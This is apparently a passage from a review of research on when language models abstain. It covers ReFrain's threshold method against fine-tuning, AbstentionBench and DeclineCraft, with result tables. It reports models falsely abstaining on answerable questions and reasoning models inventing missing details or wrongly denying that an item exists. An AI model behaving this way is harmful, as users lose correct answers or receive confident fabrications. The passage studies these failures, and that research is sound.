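Offering an "Unknown" option can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured 34.5% abstention on answerable items. It also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised both accuracy and false abstention, so a tuned model can be more accurate but give users fewer correct answers.

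Overall accuracy can hide these losses when the same training also corrects some errors. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted both the losses and the corrections. Zhang added abstention in several ways to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The test set had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones, such as questions with the correct option missing. The last column gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model rightly abstained.

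| Method | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 54.6% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in fitting | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed in fitting | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 62 | 41 | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning on abstention examples | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |
| ReFrain's score at its default threshold | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |

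CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, which trains the model with an added signal of how well image and text match, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.37 percentage points. The model lost 62 correct answers, but the net drop was small because it also corrected 41 wrong ones.

ReFrain, Zhang's own method, reverses the usual target by limiting how many correct answers are lost. Within that limit, it abstains on as many unanswerable questions as it can. A simple classifier uses the model's first output token to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable. If the estimate is below the threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang trained the classifier on both answerable and unanswerable questions, but choosing the threshold requires only answerable questions with known answers, because an unanswerable question has no correct answer to lose. With no losses allowed, the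 chance of losing any correct answer on a new group of related images is at most 1/184, provided the group is exchangeable with the 183 used to choose the threshold.

The last row uses the same score as ReFrain, so the difference between 298 lost answers and none comes entirely from the threshold. However, Zhang's results don't show that training always loses more correct answers than a threshold does. On 912 answerable questions about new images, fine-tuning on abstention examples lost four correct answers and corrected five errors, and it abstained correctly more often than ReFrain did.

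### Answering the unanswerable

A question such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no definite answer without the dog's weight. The example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of the questions lacked necessary details, and others rested on false premises or had no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

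Recall ranged from almost zero on one medical dataset to nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, often because they invented the missing details. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

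Kirichenko and colleagues found few unnecessary abstentions, and a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without adding many unnecessary ones. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and o1, are well out of date. The program that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

In *DeclineCraft*, a later test that measures both kinds of failure, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) gave 27 newer models 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concerned items, such as copper horse armour, that were added after the date of the documents the models could search. The test also records how many answerable questions a model attempts, so a model can't score well by always abstaining.

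A single search of the documents raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting. Letting the model trigger further searches lowered it in 30 of the 40, to an average of 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

Without search, turning on step-by-step thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models. In many of the lost cases, the model instead claimed that the item didn't exist. This also happened with search. After one search, Qwen3 32B with thinking on said that copper horse armour gave zero armour points because it was not a recognised item, when the right answer was four. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, and their findings on thinking and release date change if denials count as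 abstentions. A confidence threshold may not catch these replies, because a score based on agreement is at its maximum if ten sampled replies all deny that the armour exists.
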